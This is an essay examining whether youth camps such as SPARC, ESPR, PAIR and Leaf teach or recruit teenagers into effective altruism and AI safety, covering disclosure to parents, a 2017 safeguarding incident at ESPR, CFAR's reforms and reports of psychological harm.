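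The right rate depends largely on when very capable AI arrives, because safety research is worth most before then. In May 2026 The Decoder reported (*Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*) that Jack Clark put the probability at roughly 60% that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. If the chance is the same each year, that is about 30% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute published a much slower forecast in June 2026 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, which is about 3% a year.

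The two forecasts are about different events, and safety work would still have value if either came true. The need for people to check AI systems might even grow. But the gap between 3% and 30% is so large that a funder's view of AI timelines will usually matter more than any evidence about teenagers.

A 17-year-old at SPARC in 2026 will turn 25 in 2034, and a 21-year-old undergraduate will turn 25 in 2030. If the event has a 30% chance of happening each year, the chance that it hasn't happened by the time they turn 25 is about 6% for the camper and 24% for the undergraduate. Someone who believes Clark's forecast should probably fund neither and look for people who can do the work now. If the yearly chance is 3%, the figures are 78% and 89%, so the camper's disadvantage is small.

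A funder with the slower view can also wait and reach the same person at university. The delay applies only to a choice between two people of different ages, because that person finishes university in the same year whether they first hear about AI safety at 16 or at 20. A university group could reach the 2026 camper in 2029 or 2030, so the camp is worth paying for only if those extra years make a difference, for instance because the student chooses better courses or would never have joined the university group.

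## Is it right to recruit minors into a cause?

Some people who want effective altruism (EA) to grow still object to using a summer camp for teenagers to achieve this. The fullest public argument about this followed Owen Shen's post-mortem of ESPR 2017, where he had been a counsellor and helped choose the students. It was mostly between Shen and a LessWrong reader who had once helped run Christian holidays for children.

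### Shen and his critic

Shen had been a student at the 2016 camp, which drew him further into rationality and EA, and he wanted the 2017 camp to do the same for others. By the time he wrote, his colleagues had talked him out of some of this, but he was candid about the reasoning. One version was that people at the top of their fields will make most of the important discoveries, so the future depends on whether the smartest people in 20 years have good ethics, and a camp should concentrate on them. Shen didn't think the staff had reasoned so explicitly when they looked for olympiad winners, but he was sure similar reasoning had influenced them. He also wrote of a choice between roping newcomers into the community and organising the young people already in it.

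Shen's account made the critic uncomfortable, as the Christian holidays had. Children on those holidays learned computer programming and other things alongside some religious teaching, and many of the team thought the point was to convert as many children as possible and to make the Christian ones more zealous. ESPR's students had come for help with thinking clearly. The critic thought the staff were welcome to hope that students would also leave more altruistic, but that if this became the real purpose, the camp would be attracting them under "false pretences". The critic said Shen made it sound as though this had happened, but did not claim that it had.

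Shen replied that he had mixed up his own hopes with the camp's aims. Other staff had raised the same concerns at the time, so he hadn't tried very hard to promote his own agenda, and he thought the same was true of other staff with agendas. Two guest speakers had talked about EA and existential risk, but most classes and activities were on mathematical and psychological topics, as advertised. He disowned the argument about the ethics of the smartest people.

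The critic was only partly reassured. By Shen's account, the camp had kept to its advertised purpose because his colleagues resisted, and another year's staff might not resist. The critic wanted ESPR to make being a good counsellor an explicit goal, so that the camp would stay the same even if half the staff were enthusiastic about EA. If a camp could become an EA recruitment drive under the name of rationality, it could also become one for the Roman Catholic Church with different staff.

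The critic also thought deception would be self-defeating. Staff who disliked recruiting would leave, and only those comfortable with it would remain. Able students would notice and stop applying, until the camp attracted only teenagers who already held the views the camp favored or whose parents did. Shen agreed that this was a reasonable worry.

So far this doesn't seem to have happened. The organisers count the 2026 camp as ESPR's ninth, and the eleven staff ESPR lists include a family therapist, a former astronaut instructor and a mathematician who used to organise maths and art camps. Four of the eleven work on AI safety or help run a research program on it. That is a large share for a camp on general reasoning, though the staff are far less uniform than the critic feared. But Shen's colleagues did push back, so the camp's survival doesn't show what would have happened if they had given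 in.

Shen conceded most of the argument. He agreed that it is bad to say a camp is about one thing when it is about another, that pushing an ideology hard does not work for long, and that it would be bad to run ESPR mainly for its impact on the world. He still thought it would be great if more students got into EA, and he saw nothing wrong with explicit efforts such as careers workshops for university students.

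He added that at the camp he had only wanted the students to have a good time, and that participants had rated him the easiest staff member to talk to. He knew this would sound like hindsight. His account is probably true, but the worry remains because students are more likely to adopt the opinions of a counsellor they like.

### Did the camps mislead applicants?

According to Shen, the 2017 program included machine learning, cognitive psychology, EA, cryptocurrencies and salsa dancing, so students got roughly the classes they had signed up for. The organisers did not tell them that some of the staff hoped to draw them into a movement, or that the funder expected the camp to steer them towards problems the funder considered important.

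Teachers often have hopes for their pupils that they don't announce. Any parent could guess that a maths teacher may want some pupils to become mathematicians, but few would guess that a camp on rationality had close ties to a movement with strong views on which careers and charities matter most and on how the world might end. Many families would have wanted to know this before applying, so the organisers should have told them.

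Some parents would have sent their children anyway. The organisation behind the Christian holidays had "Scripture" in its name, and parents who weren't Christians still used it. Those parents had fair warning, yet the critic had still disliked working with people who saw the children mainly as possible converts. Honest advertising would therefore not have fully answered the objection. Near the end of the exchange, the critic said the fault was treating students as means rather than ends, which a camp could do even if it stated its aims at the top of its website.

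The critic could see why organisers might be tempted to keep quiet about their aims, since a camp that promised to make people more altruistic would get few applicants, and those few would probably be exceptionally altruistic already. Applications to Leaf, the British program for teenagers, suggest that this is too pessimistic and that many teenagers will apply to study ethics under its own name. In early 2024 Leaf received 1,563 applications for three online courses, "The Mathematics of Morality", "Dilemmas and Dangers in AI" and "History to Shape History". Leaf's director wrote that the morality course had five times as many applications as the AI course and ten times as many as the history course, which works out at about 1,200, 240 and 120. But an online course is a much smaller commitment than ten days away from home, and none of the titles mentions EA.

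Shen's view of admissions raises another problem of honesty. He came to think that if impact was the goal, ESPR should give more weight to whether applicants already knew about EA or rationality, and less to technical ability. Students chosen this way would know roughly what they were joining. But ESPR advertises for mathematically talented students, so an applicant who lost a place to a weaker mathematician because of this preference would have a fair complaint. ESPR's published criteria don't suggest that the organisers adopted the idea.

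### Are teenagers too easily influenced?

Even students who know what a camp is for may be too young to resist its influence. In a comment on Shlegeris's 2020 post in favour of outreach to school pupils, a former ESPR student who first attended at 17 thought pupils were much more impressionable than undergraduates, especially around people they respected. The commenter admitted that leaving school was an arbitrary place to draw the line. They were very glad to have gone to ESPR and thought it had significantly increased the good they would do in their life, but they knew others who had had a bad time.

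Shlegeris had unintentionally strengthened the objection by writing that one benefit of working with younger people is that they might be easier to convert, because they have lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting. That saves recruiters effort, but it should worry parents, since a student with low standards is just as easy to win over to a bad idea.

SPARC and ESPR students have good reason to respect their instructors, several of whom did well in the contests the students care about. One ESPR instructor had a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Staff and students also live and eat together for the whole camp and can talk late into the evening. Few schoolteachers spend that much time with their pupils or impress them as much.

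Yan Zhang, SPARC's director, has the best reply to this. He told Davey that the instructors talk about EA a lot but don't push students to join, and that exposing students to good ideas is a healthier way to mentor them. Davey adds that they don't push students towards AI either, but encourage them to do good in whatever field they choose.

Exposing students to a cause is different from pushing them into it, but an instructor may find it hard to tell which they are doing. Instructors who never urge anybody to act still choose the topics, invite the guests and perhaps look more pleased when a student agrees with them. SPARC's instructors taught the core ideas of EA and made time for one-to-one conversations. A sixteen-year-old could feel no pressure and still learn which opinions the most impressive adults held.

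Students would benefit from hearing equally impressive adults who disagree. Neither camp publicly describes any session involving a critic of EA or of the argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The camps do teach students to be wary of persuasion in general. Zhang told Davey that people at SPARC openly point out one another's biases, and that he thinks this matters more than the classes on bias. ESPR has a class on noticing rhetoric, but persuasion is harder to notice when it comes from a friend who sincerely believes what they are saying.

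A more general defence is that other ideas will shape teenagers anyway, so, as one commenter suggested, EA's supporters might as well share their own carefully. Leaf's director argues more specifically that schools encourage clever teenagers to get into university and show how intelligent they are, without asking what they should use their intelligence for. These teenagers are already choosing degrees and internships, so by default they choose careers that bring status or please their families. On this view, adults are not being neutral when they say nothing about careers.

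Another commenter replied that the amount of influence matters, and that people don't normally influence teenagers so strongly and deliberately towards any set of values. This isn't quite right, because many religious families and schools do so for eighteen years. But parents know about that influence, since they chose it.

Teenagers also hear about EA in other ways. *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* covers 63 British teenagers who were interested in it. 22% had first heard of it through Leaf, 11% through Non-Trivial, 21% through friends, 14% at school and 10% through the philosopher Peter Singer. So about two thirds had found it without either program, and the true share may be higher, because the teenagers seem to have been in touch with Leaf already. This supports the claim that ideas reach teenagers anyway, but it doesn't show that hearing about EA from a friend affects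 them as much as spending ten days with people who have built their careers on it.

### What parents know

One commenter thought Shlegeris had largely overlooked parents. The commenter argued that a teenager who discovered EA might give away their pocket money, move abroad or abandon the career their parents had in mind, and the parents might have good reason to complain in public. Parents of a university student could be just as unhappy but would have less right to object. The commenter was mostly concerned about EA's reputation. The moral complaint is more serious, because it applies even if parents never find out that the organisers had undisclosed hopes for their child.

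In the parents' sections of the ESPR and PAIR FAQs, the organisers explain how students will travel, promise to meet minors at the airport, mention staff trained in first aid and crisis intervention, and invite questions. This safety advice is sensible, but the sections don't mention the camps' history with EA and AI risk or what the staff hope students will go on to do. A determined parent could learn from the staff biographies on ESPR's website that the executive director leads an AI alignment research group, but would still need to know what alignment is and why its researchers might want to meet gifted teenagers.

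Part of the critic's first complaint to Shen was that parents were paying for one thing and getting another. The critic withdrew this on learning that ESPR was free, but free places may make the problem worse. Parents who pay for a camp can demand an explanation, and a camp that loses enough of them will go out of business. A free camp depends on donors, and some of SPARC's and ESPR's donors have wanted the students to take an interest in particular problems.

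On the other hand, a seventeen-year-old is old enough to hear an argument about charity or AI without a parent's permission, and some ESPR students are 18 or 19. Nobody expects parents to approve every book a teenager borrows from a library. Parents who see what a program does may also like it. Leaf's director raised £5,600 from participants' parents, nearly a fifth of the roughly £30,000 cost of a round of online courses. But these were presumably the happiest parents, and their children had studied at home rather than at a camp.

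This defence supports the student's right to hear ideas, but students, like their parents, need to know what a camp is for to use that right. If the organisers described their aims fully, a seventeen-year-old and their parents could agree to the camp as freely as to any other residential course, and the objection about parents would mostly disappear. What remained of it would be stronger for SPARC's youngest students than for anyone at ESPR, where the minimum age is 16.

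### A worldview that claims a whole life

Another reply to the claim that somebody always influences teenagers was specific to EA. The commenter thought EA's values were more "totalizing" than most alternatives, meaning that they take up more of a person's life, and thought that people who encounter them are more likely to be drawn in and stay.

The argument about existential risk shows how this could happen. Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that one researcher's career lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. The expected gain is 1,000 lives, more than almost any doctor could save. By the same method, a researcher who spends an evening on a hobby gives up whatever they could have achieved in that time, and the calculation sets no point at which they have done enough. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion change in the risk of extinction,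 so the argument is open to dispute. But a sixteen-year-old at a camp would probably hear it from people who had been answering objections to it for years.

Shlegeris himself worried that people who joined EA very young would explore less and end up as worse thinkers. He had noticed that people who get into EA sometimes lose interest in intellectual hobbies. For example, someone might stop thinking about mathematics for fun because they need to learn about AI safety. If he is right, a camp that selects students for their love of mathematics could weaken that love by recruiting them.

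Someone who found EA towards the end of school later said it had been hard to resist because they were struggling to see what their life would be, and joining people who were doing something that mattered seemed an obvious choice. They wished that others had described worldviews to them without recommending one, and that EA had done more of this when talking with young people.

The main defence of SPARC and ESPR is that they teach many other things. ESPR's organisers say that former students compose music, found startups, research AI and write science fiction. Shen had come to doubt that the frameworks of EA and rationality were correct, and thought it would be good for people with similar values to explore elsewhere. Chen credits SPARC with making him more willing to take unconventional paths, such as more or less dropping out of high school to train for the olympiad. That choice has nothing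 to do with EA or AI, but some parents would worry about it more than about a talk on charity.

Many former students are also glad they went. In *SPARC applications are now live*, an alumnus told other teenagers that they wouldn't regret applying and shouldn't overlook the value of finding their "tribe", especially if they lived far from other rationalists. This praise is sincere, and it matters that students value the experience. But people who have joined a cause are usually glad that somebody introduced them to it, so gratitude alone can't show whether a camp taught well or recruited successfully. Students who rejected the main ideas but were still glad they went would be better evidence of good teaching.

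### Leaf in Oxford

One such witness wrote about Leaf, whose early programs dealt with EA much more directly than SPARC or ESPR did. *Cherwell*'s "The 'cult' that recruited Oxbridge students… including me" describes the ten-day summer school that Leaf held at Lady Margaret Hall, Oxford, in 2022. The writer says Leaf spent more than £2,000 on each participant, including restaurant meals every night, escape rooms and bowling. In the sessions, students ranked the world's problems, identified neglected suffering and planned careers. They weighed farm animals against bioweapons and discussed whether a hostile AI was the greatest threat. The discussion tended to move away from global poverty and climate change towards existential risks, though the writer doubts that everyone was convinced.

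Leaf also showed the students promotional videos about Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and EA donor who has since been sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. The students found his strategy of making as much money as possible in order to give it away "blindingly shortsighted", and they disliked his villa in the Bahamas. This is decent evidence that teenagers are less impressionable than critics fear, since many adults in EA admired him. However, the students objected to his politics and lifestyle, and had no way of knowing about the fraud.

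About a month after first hearing of EA, the writer, barely 17, was at a conference in Berlin with Oxford finalists, civil servants and researchers. When somebody asked whether EA was a cult, most of the group cheerfully agreed that it was somewhat like one. The writer mentions "thousands of dollars of crypto money" spent along the way. Whoever arranged the trip, inviting a teenager to a movement's conference abroad so soon after a first introduction goes well beyond teaching.

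Other participants had mixed opinions. One came away thinking EA was too numerical and lacked empathy. Another thought it had become preoccupied with expanding its membership. A participant from a working-class background had never experienced Oxbridge-style learning before, and said the debates still influenced their thinking about how to do good with a career.

The writer is surprisingly positive, despite using the word "cult" in the headline. They are no longer formally involved in EA, but they have been vegetarian since Leaf, want a career that does some good, and accept that EA may have had its intended effect on them. Their main regret is that it didn't have that effect on enough of the others. They suspect that many "co-converts" were more interested in essay prizes and free trips to European capitals, and never took the moral lesson to heart.

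Leaf's staff have been fairly open about their aims when writing for EA's supporters. *Staff and mentors needed for Leaf programmes* describes a later residential as an exploration of "ambitious aims like preventing human extinction", after which each student would have a mentor to help with projects, careers and connections. Leaf's director later reviewed the 2022 summer school and counted it a success that the program had encouraged some engagement with EA and longtermism. He noted that participants seemed to have changed their views on which causes mattered, and was disappointed by how few stayed engaged. Anyone who judges a summer school by these results is at least partly recruiting. When Cherwell asked him for comment, he talked about former students who were researching government decisions and raising money for cost-effective charities, and did not mention EA.

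SPARC's organisers likewise describe their camp differently to donors and to families. But Leaf's students could see from the sessions what the adults cared about, and could challenge their views. SPARC spent perhaps a tenth of its class time or less on AI risk in 2016 and 2017, which gave its instructors less opportunity to promote the cause but also made it harder for students to notice if they were doing so.

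### The word "convert"

People in EA have also argued about whether to call this recruitment "conversion". After Shlegeris wrote that younger people might be easier to convert, one commenter advised against the word because it could make people uncomfortable and damage the movement's reputation. Another thought the attitude behind the word was also ineffective, and preferred to give people information that would help them make better decisions by their own standards. Shlegeris answered that he had thought about the word and kept it because it was concise and standard in marketing.

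Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a conversion in marketing is a particular action, such as buying a product or making a donation. Shlegeris had no particular action in mind, they said, so readers would naturally take the word in its religious sense. They considered this especially dangerous in a discussion of school pupils, given how many cults and near-cults had arisen in communities close to EA. Someone else thought the real danger was that policing one another's language would make people hesitant to do outreach. They wanted EA's supporters to laugh at the complaint, and thought a little damage to EA's reputation might even be good if it helped the movement stand out.

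What organisers count matters more than whether they use the word, because they can avoid it and still count converts. An organiser who tracks a conversion rate will record a well-informed student's decision against EA as a failure, but one who wants teenagers to decide for themselves has to be content with it. When the commenter in the same discussion guessed that the conversion rate was below 1%, somebody replied that ESPR had changed since its early years and was not trying to maximise that rate. If that's accurate, ESPR had by 2020 moved close to what Shen's critic had asked for.

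### When does a camp teach, and when does it recruit?

Shen and his critic agreed about more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both wanted more altruistic people in the world, and both thought a camp should do what it advertises. The critic had no quarrel with staff who privately hoped that students would become more altruistic. Zhang's account of mentorship is compatible with all of this. People on both sides could probably accept that a camp was teaching and not recruiting if it met four conditions:

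- The organisers tell families what they tell donors, including who pays and what they hope students will do.
- Students can skip sessions, and they hear from capable people who disagree with the staff.
- The staff regard a student who understands their arguments and rejects them as a success.
- Places, travel money and later support don't depend on a student's interest in the cause.

The critic would presumably also want the organisers to put these conditions in writing, so that they would outlast the current staff. The camps' public descriptions in 2026 meet some of them:

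| Condition | SPARC | ESPR | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families and donors get the same information | AI safety classes described to donors but not on the main public pages | AI, the main funder and the staff's research described, but not the staff's hopes | Focus on AI clear, but no funder named |
| Students can skip sessions and hear critics | Some choice of activities, no critics mentioned | Classes optional, no critics mentioned | Student-led activities, no critics mentioned |
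| Rejecting the staff's views counts as success | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Support doesn't depend on the cause | Past support for maths contests, writers and college applications | Support for former students, terms not stated | Same team as ESPR |

SPARC does worst on openness. *Quantitative rigor meets personal growth*, its 2026 home page, offers students classes "from causal modeling to cognitive science" and meetings with academics, chief executives and philanthropists. The 2024 home page made the same offer in the same words. A parent who read only this would not learn about the AI safety classes, the speakers from Anthropic or the trading firms that pay for the camp, all of which the organisers describe to donors on Manifund. The difference between what families and donors are told is smaller than it was in 2015, though, because the 2026 appeal to donors mentions AI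 safety only as a subject and not as a career.

PAIR's students know from its name that they will study AI, but the organisers don't tell them that many people who run such programs hope to reduce the risks from it. PAIR's FAQ includes a question about who runs the camp and how it is funded, but the answer covers only who runs it. ESPR's answer to the same question names Carina Initiatives as a funder but omits Jaan Tallinn's 2025 grant. The closest ESPR's organisers come to stating a moral aim is one that few parents would object to. *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* lists "Caring about things is good, actually" first among the themes that students appreciate.

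The organisers could fix most of the gaps in disclosure with a paragraph on each website. SPARC's could mention its AI safety classes, its staff's employers and the trading firms, which also have an interest in meeting its students. Outsiders would find it harder to check how staff treat a student who hears the case about AI risk and rejects it. If the camps invited a well-informed sceptic to speak each summer and said so in their publicity, students would at least know before arriving that disagreement was welcome.

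## Were students harmed?

One serious safeguarding failure at the camps is on public record. In August 2017 a man helping at ESPR, who was later publicly accused of abuse, invited a student under 18 to leave the camp early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. The student did not go. CFAR, which helped run the camp, believed that no student was harmed. The only evidence about psychological harm, such as distress or isolation after a camp, is a few anecdotes.

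### The invitation at ESPR in 2017

The man had been around CFAR for two years. He had attended its workshops, helped at the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program in 2015 and made friends among the staff. Some staff, including friends of his, found his behaviour manipulative or unethical at times, and they kept him out of several events. But they had no consistent policy, and nobody kept him out of ESPR.

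CFAR knew of no allegations of abuse when it let him help there. But it later called the decision "particularly unwise" because many of its staff already thought he was sometimes manipulative and often dismissive of ordinary ethical norms. CFAR considered it an obvious error to ignore this when choosing adults to work with teenagers.

By CFAR's account, he persuaded one of its staff members to ask the camp's director for permission to invite the student. Several other staff members stepped in to prevent the trip, but by then the student had already decided against it. CFAR did not say what the director answered, or whether anyone told the student's parents at the time. The staff might still have stopped the trip if the student had wanted to go, but a camp should not have to rely on a teenager to be the first to refuse.

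The student does not believe they were harmed, which is the best evidence available on that point. CFAR's belief about the other students is weaker evidence, since CFAR had an interest in the answer and didn't explain how it had checked. But CFAR told ESPR's students and their parents about the allegations once they became public, which gave anyone with a complaint a reason to come forward.

### What CFAR changed

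CFAR first described the invitation publicly in 2019, after it had dealt with the man in several stages. The dates of its three statements come from CFAR's *Updates Archive*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2017 | The man invites the student; CFAR stops inviting him to youth programs |
| January 2018 | A former partner takes allegations of abuse to a CFAR disputes panel |
| April 2018 | The panel recommends against a ban, and CFAR's leaders agree |
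| 21 September 2018 | After three public posts about him, CFAR bans him provisionally and disbands the panel |
| 23 November 2018 | CFAR announces a permanent ban and stricter vetting |
| 21 March 2019 | CFAR publishes its account of the ESPR invitation |

Between the camp and the first ban, he could still go to CFAR's events for adults, and he came to at least two parties after his former partner had complained. CFAR later thought it should have banned him from everything in 2017. The staff member who had asked the director for permission left in November 2018. CFAR blamed that person's mistake mostly on the man's influence, but CFAR and the staff member agreed to part because of the incident and because they were already heading in different directions.

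The disputes panel failed in several ways. It consisted of three unpaid volunteers, one of them a CFAR employee. For privacy reasons they left the allegations out of their report to CFAR's leaders, who therefore didn't know what the former partner had said. CFAR later admitted that the report repeated the man's stories about himself almost word for word, and that its leaders should have noticed something was wrong. The panel had no policy on when to contact an accused person's other former partners, who might have revealed a pattern. After the allegations became public, the panel sent an email that included the accuser's name. CFAR apologised for this and took responsibility for not giving the volunteers enough resources or oversight.

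In November CFAR announced stronger filters and reference checks for staff and volunteers, and limits on who could attend its events. By March it had also made it easier for staff to veto an invitation or record a concern. The reference checks come closest to fixing what went wrong in 2017. Nobody at CFAR had looked up the man's old writings online, and CFAR thought a search might have shown that several earlier communities had thrown him out. A criminal-record check might have found nothing, since CFAR mentions no conviction.

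CFAR gave two main reasons for its mistakes. Its staff had worked hard on the curriculum but spent little time vetting volunteers and guests, because they did not see protecting students from dangerous people as a core part of their job. They had also underrated procedures that work even when somebody is manipulating the people who follow them. At ESPR, for example, a rule that no adult may invite a student to leave the site would have let the director refuse the request at once, without having to decide whether to trust the man.

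CFAR's first two statements didn't mention ESPR. One reader later complained that CFAR had seemed to reveal as little as it could get away with. The March statement's main author replied that he and Salamon had spent a lot of time checking their account for bias, and he thought it made CFAR look more culpable than it was. Another critic, who had pressed CFAR's leaders for a fuller account, then accepted that the March statement was candid. But the critic argued that the leaders must have known much of its content six months earlier, and that their early statements had understated the mistakes. That complaint is fair, at least for ESPR, because CFAR had known about the invitation since 2017.

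### Have the camps learned from it?

In his 2020 post on outreach to school pupils, Shlegeris mentioned the risk of abuse in one sentence, saying it would arise if more organisations worked with minors in person. In 2021 a commenter replied that the risk deserved far more attention. ESPR, one of the two programs Shlegeris had cited as promising, had already failed to protect its students from a man later credibly accused of serious abuse. The commenter called this "a terrible track record" and a strong reason not to pursue such outreach without strong assurance that people had learned the right lessons. Neither the post nor the other comments gave that assurance, and the camps' organisers don't seem to have replied.

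"Track record" is a strong term for one incident when SPARC and ESPR had run about a dozen camps between them before the pandemic. But outsiders learned of the invitation only because people unconnected with the camp accused the man of something else, so there may have been other incidents that stayed private.

The demand for assurance is harder to answer. CFAR said in a later progress report that it had reformed its hiring, admissions and conduct policies. The critic who had complained about the timing wrote that a cynic would call this marking your own homework, and suggested more openness about the changes and perhaps an outside review. Neither camp appears to have said publicly whether it adopted CFAR's reforms. CFAR handed ESPR to a new organisation in May 2019, two months after publishing its account, and the new organisation was free to write its own rules. SPARC stayed under CFAR's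 sponsorship for longer, but its own organisers ran it.

ESPR has also had a different director since 2019, and CFAR had already ruled out any further staff or volunteer role for the employee who passed on the request. The new leaders may well be more careful, but families can't tell that from the change in leadership alone.

### Psychological effects

Students can also be harmed without anybody misbehaving. The former ESPR student who knew others with bad experiences of the camp thought rationality was much more to blame than EA, which the camp had not strongly emphasised. The commenter didn't say what had gone wrong or how many students were affected.

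Shlegeris drew the same distinction. He thought contact with the rationality community could make people feel isolated and alienated from society. He saw some good in that, but feared it would make them less motivated to do the dull work that conventional success requires, which might hurt their grades or college admissions. He had also noticed that the community's ideas sometimes "really mess people up", and gave the example of people who pursue strange lines of thought and then decide to become monks. This made him hesitate to recommend that young people get too involved, a worry he did not have about EA.

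Shlegeris supported outreach to teenagers, so he had no reason to exaggerate these risks. But he gave no numbers and did not say whether any of the people he had in mind had attended SPARC or ESPR. A commenter who had helped run Yale's EA group shared his concerns and thought the risks outweighed the benefits of outreach based purely on rationality. The commenter was more optimistic about teaching EA with some rationality, and suggested that a course could also cover how to keep altruism sustainable and why other interests are worth having.

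Some students welcome the change that worried Shlegeris. Chen says SPARC made him more willing to take unconventional paths, such as a gap year, though he hadn't taken a gap year himself. Whether a student's new independence is a benefit depends partly on how things turn out, and students for whom it went badly are less likely to write about it.

Shlegeris compared his concerns to those in Salamon's essay "Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles", which discusses how thinking about AI risk sometimes disorients people. Salamon was one of SPARC's founders and believed the risk was real. A student who becomes convinced that AI may end or transform the world within a decade could reasonably wonder whether exams, savings or a long medical degree still matter. An adult in the same position usually has a job, a household and old friends who carry on as before. The student may be just as disoriented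 if the belief is correct, so a camp can't avoid the problem simply by teaching accurately.

CFAR's staff ran into similar problems with adults. The person who wrote most of CFAR's March 2019 statement later wrote that the staff had put a lot of effort into teaching rationality and discussing existential risk without damaging people psychologically. He said harm sometimes happened anyway, which was why the training for workshop mentors covered it so heavily. Salamon agreed about the effort but thought he understated the harm to some staff, especially in CFAR's early years. Part of it came from "debugging", in which one person helps another find and fix problems in their thinking or habits. She added that most people at CFAR, particularly in recent years, had suffered little or no such harm.

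They were writing about CFAR's employees and workshops, so this is not evidence that students at the camps suffered. But it does show that experienced teachers of this material sometimes hurt people even when they were trying to be careful. The camps also give instructors time alone with students, and a sixteen-year-old would probably find it harder than a colleague would to tell an admired adult to stop probing.

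All of these reports are anecdotes, so they can't show how common bad experiences are or whether the camps caused them. Many mental illnesses first appear in the late teens and early twenties, so some former students would have become ill even if they hadn't attended. Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of how SPARC or ESPR affects students' mental health.

The staff's impressions can't settle the question either. If 2% of students suffered lasting harm, a camp of 30 would have no cases in about 55% of summers (0.98³⁰). In the other summers, the trouble might start only after the student had gone home. Yet a 2% rate would mean about eight people among the almost 400 former students of ESPR and its sister camps.

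The camps could learn much more if someone independent surveyed students before the camp and again a year later, and did the same with finalists who didn't get a place, as a comparison group. In ESPR's 2017 survey, most participants were very glad they had come, but the survey measured how they felt about the camp, not how they were coping months afterwards.

### What the camps publish now

Neither camp appears to publish a safeguarding policy, with written rules on how staff protect students and respond to concerns. ESPR's safety advice to parents covers only travel and staff training, though that training includes crisis intervention, which is relevant to psychological harm as well as accidents. The organisers attribute ESPR's minimum age of 16 to restrictions at the venue, so it doesn't appear to be a protective rule.

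The house in Somerset has around 20 bedrooms for about 30 students and a dozen staff, so many people presumably share rooms. Some of the students are 18 or 19. At PAIR they can be as old as 21, according to *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026*. A residential camp for minors needs rules about who sleeps where, but ESPR's information for parents doesn't include any.

It also doesn't cover how the organisers vet staff and guests, whether an adult may be alone with a student, who may take students off site, or how staff may contact them after the camp. The 2017 incident involved at least two of these. SPARC, which accepts some students younger than ESPR's minimum age, doesn't appear to publish rules on any of this either.

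The organisers may have such rules and send them to families after admission, and SPARC's university venue may impose its own. Publishing the rules would take almost no effort and would address much of the 2021 criticism. It would be most useful to also name someone outside the staff who can receive complaints, because ESPR asks parents with concerns to contact the organisers, and a student's complaint might be about an organiser.
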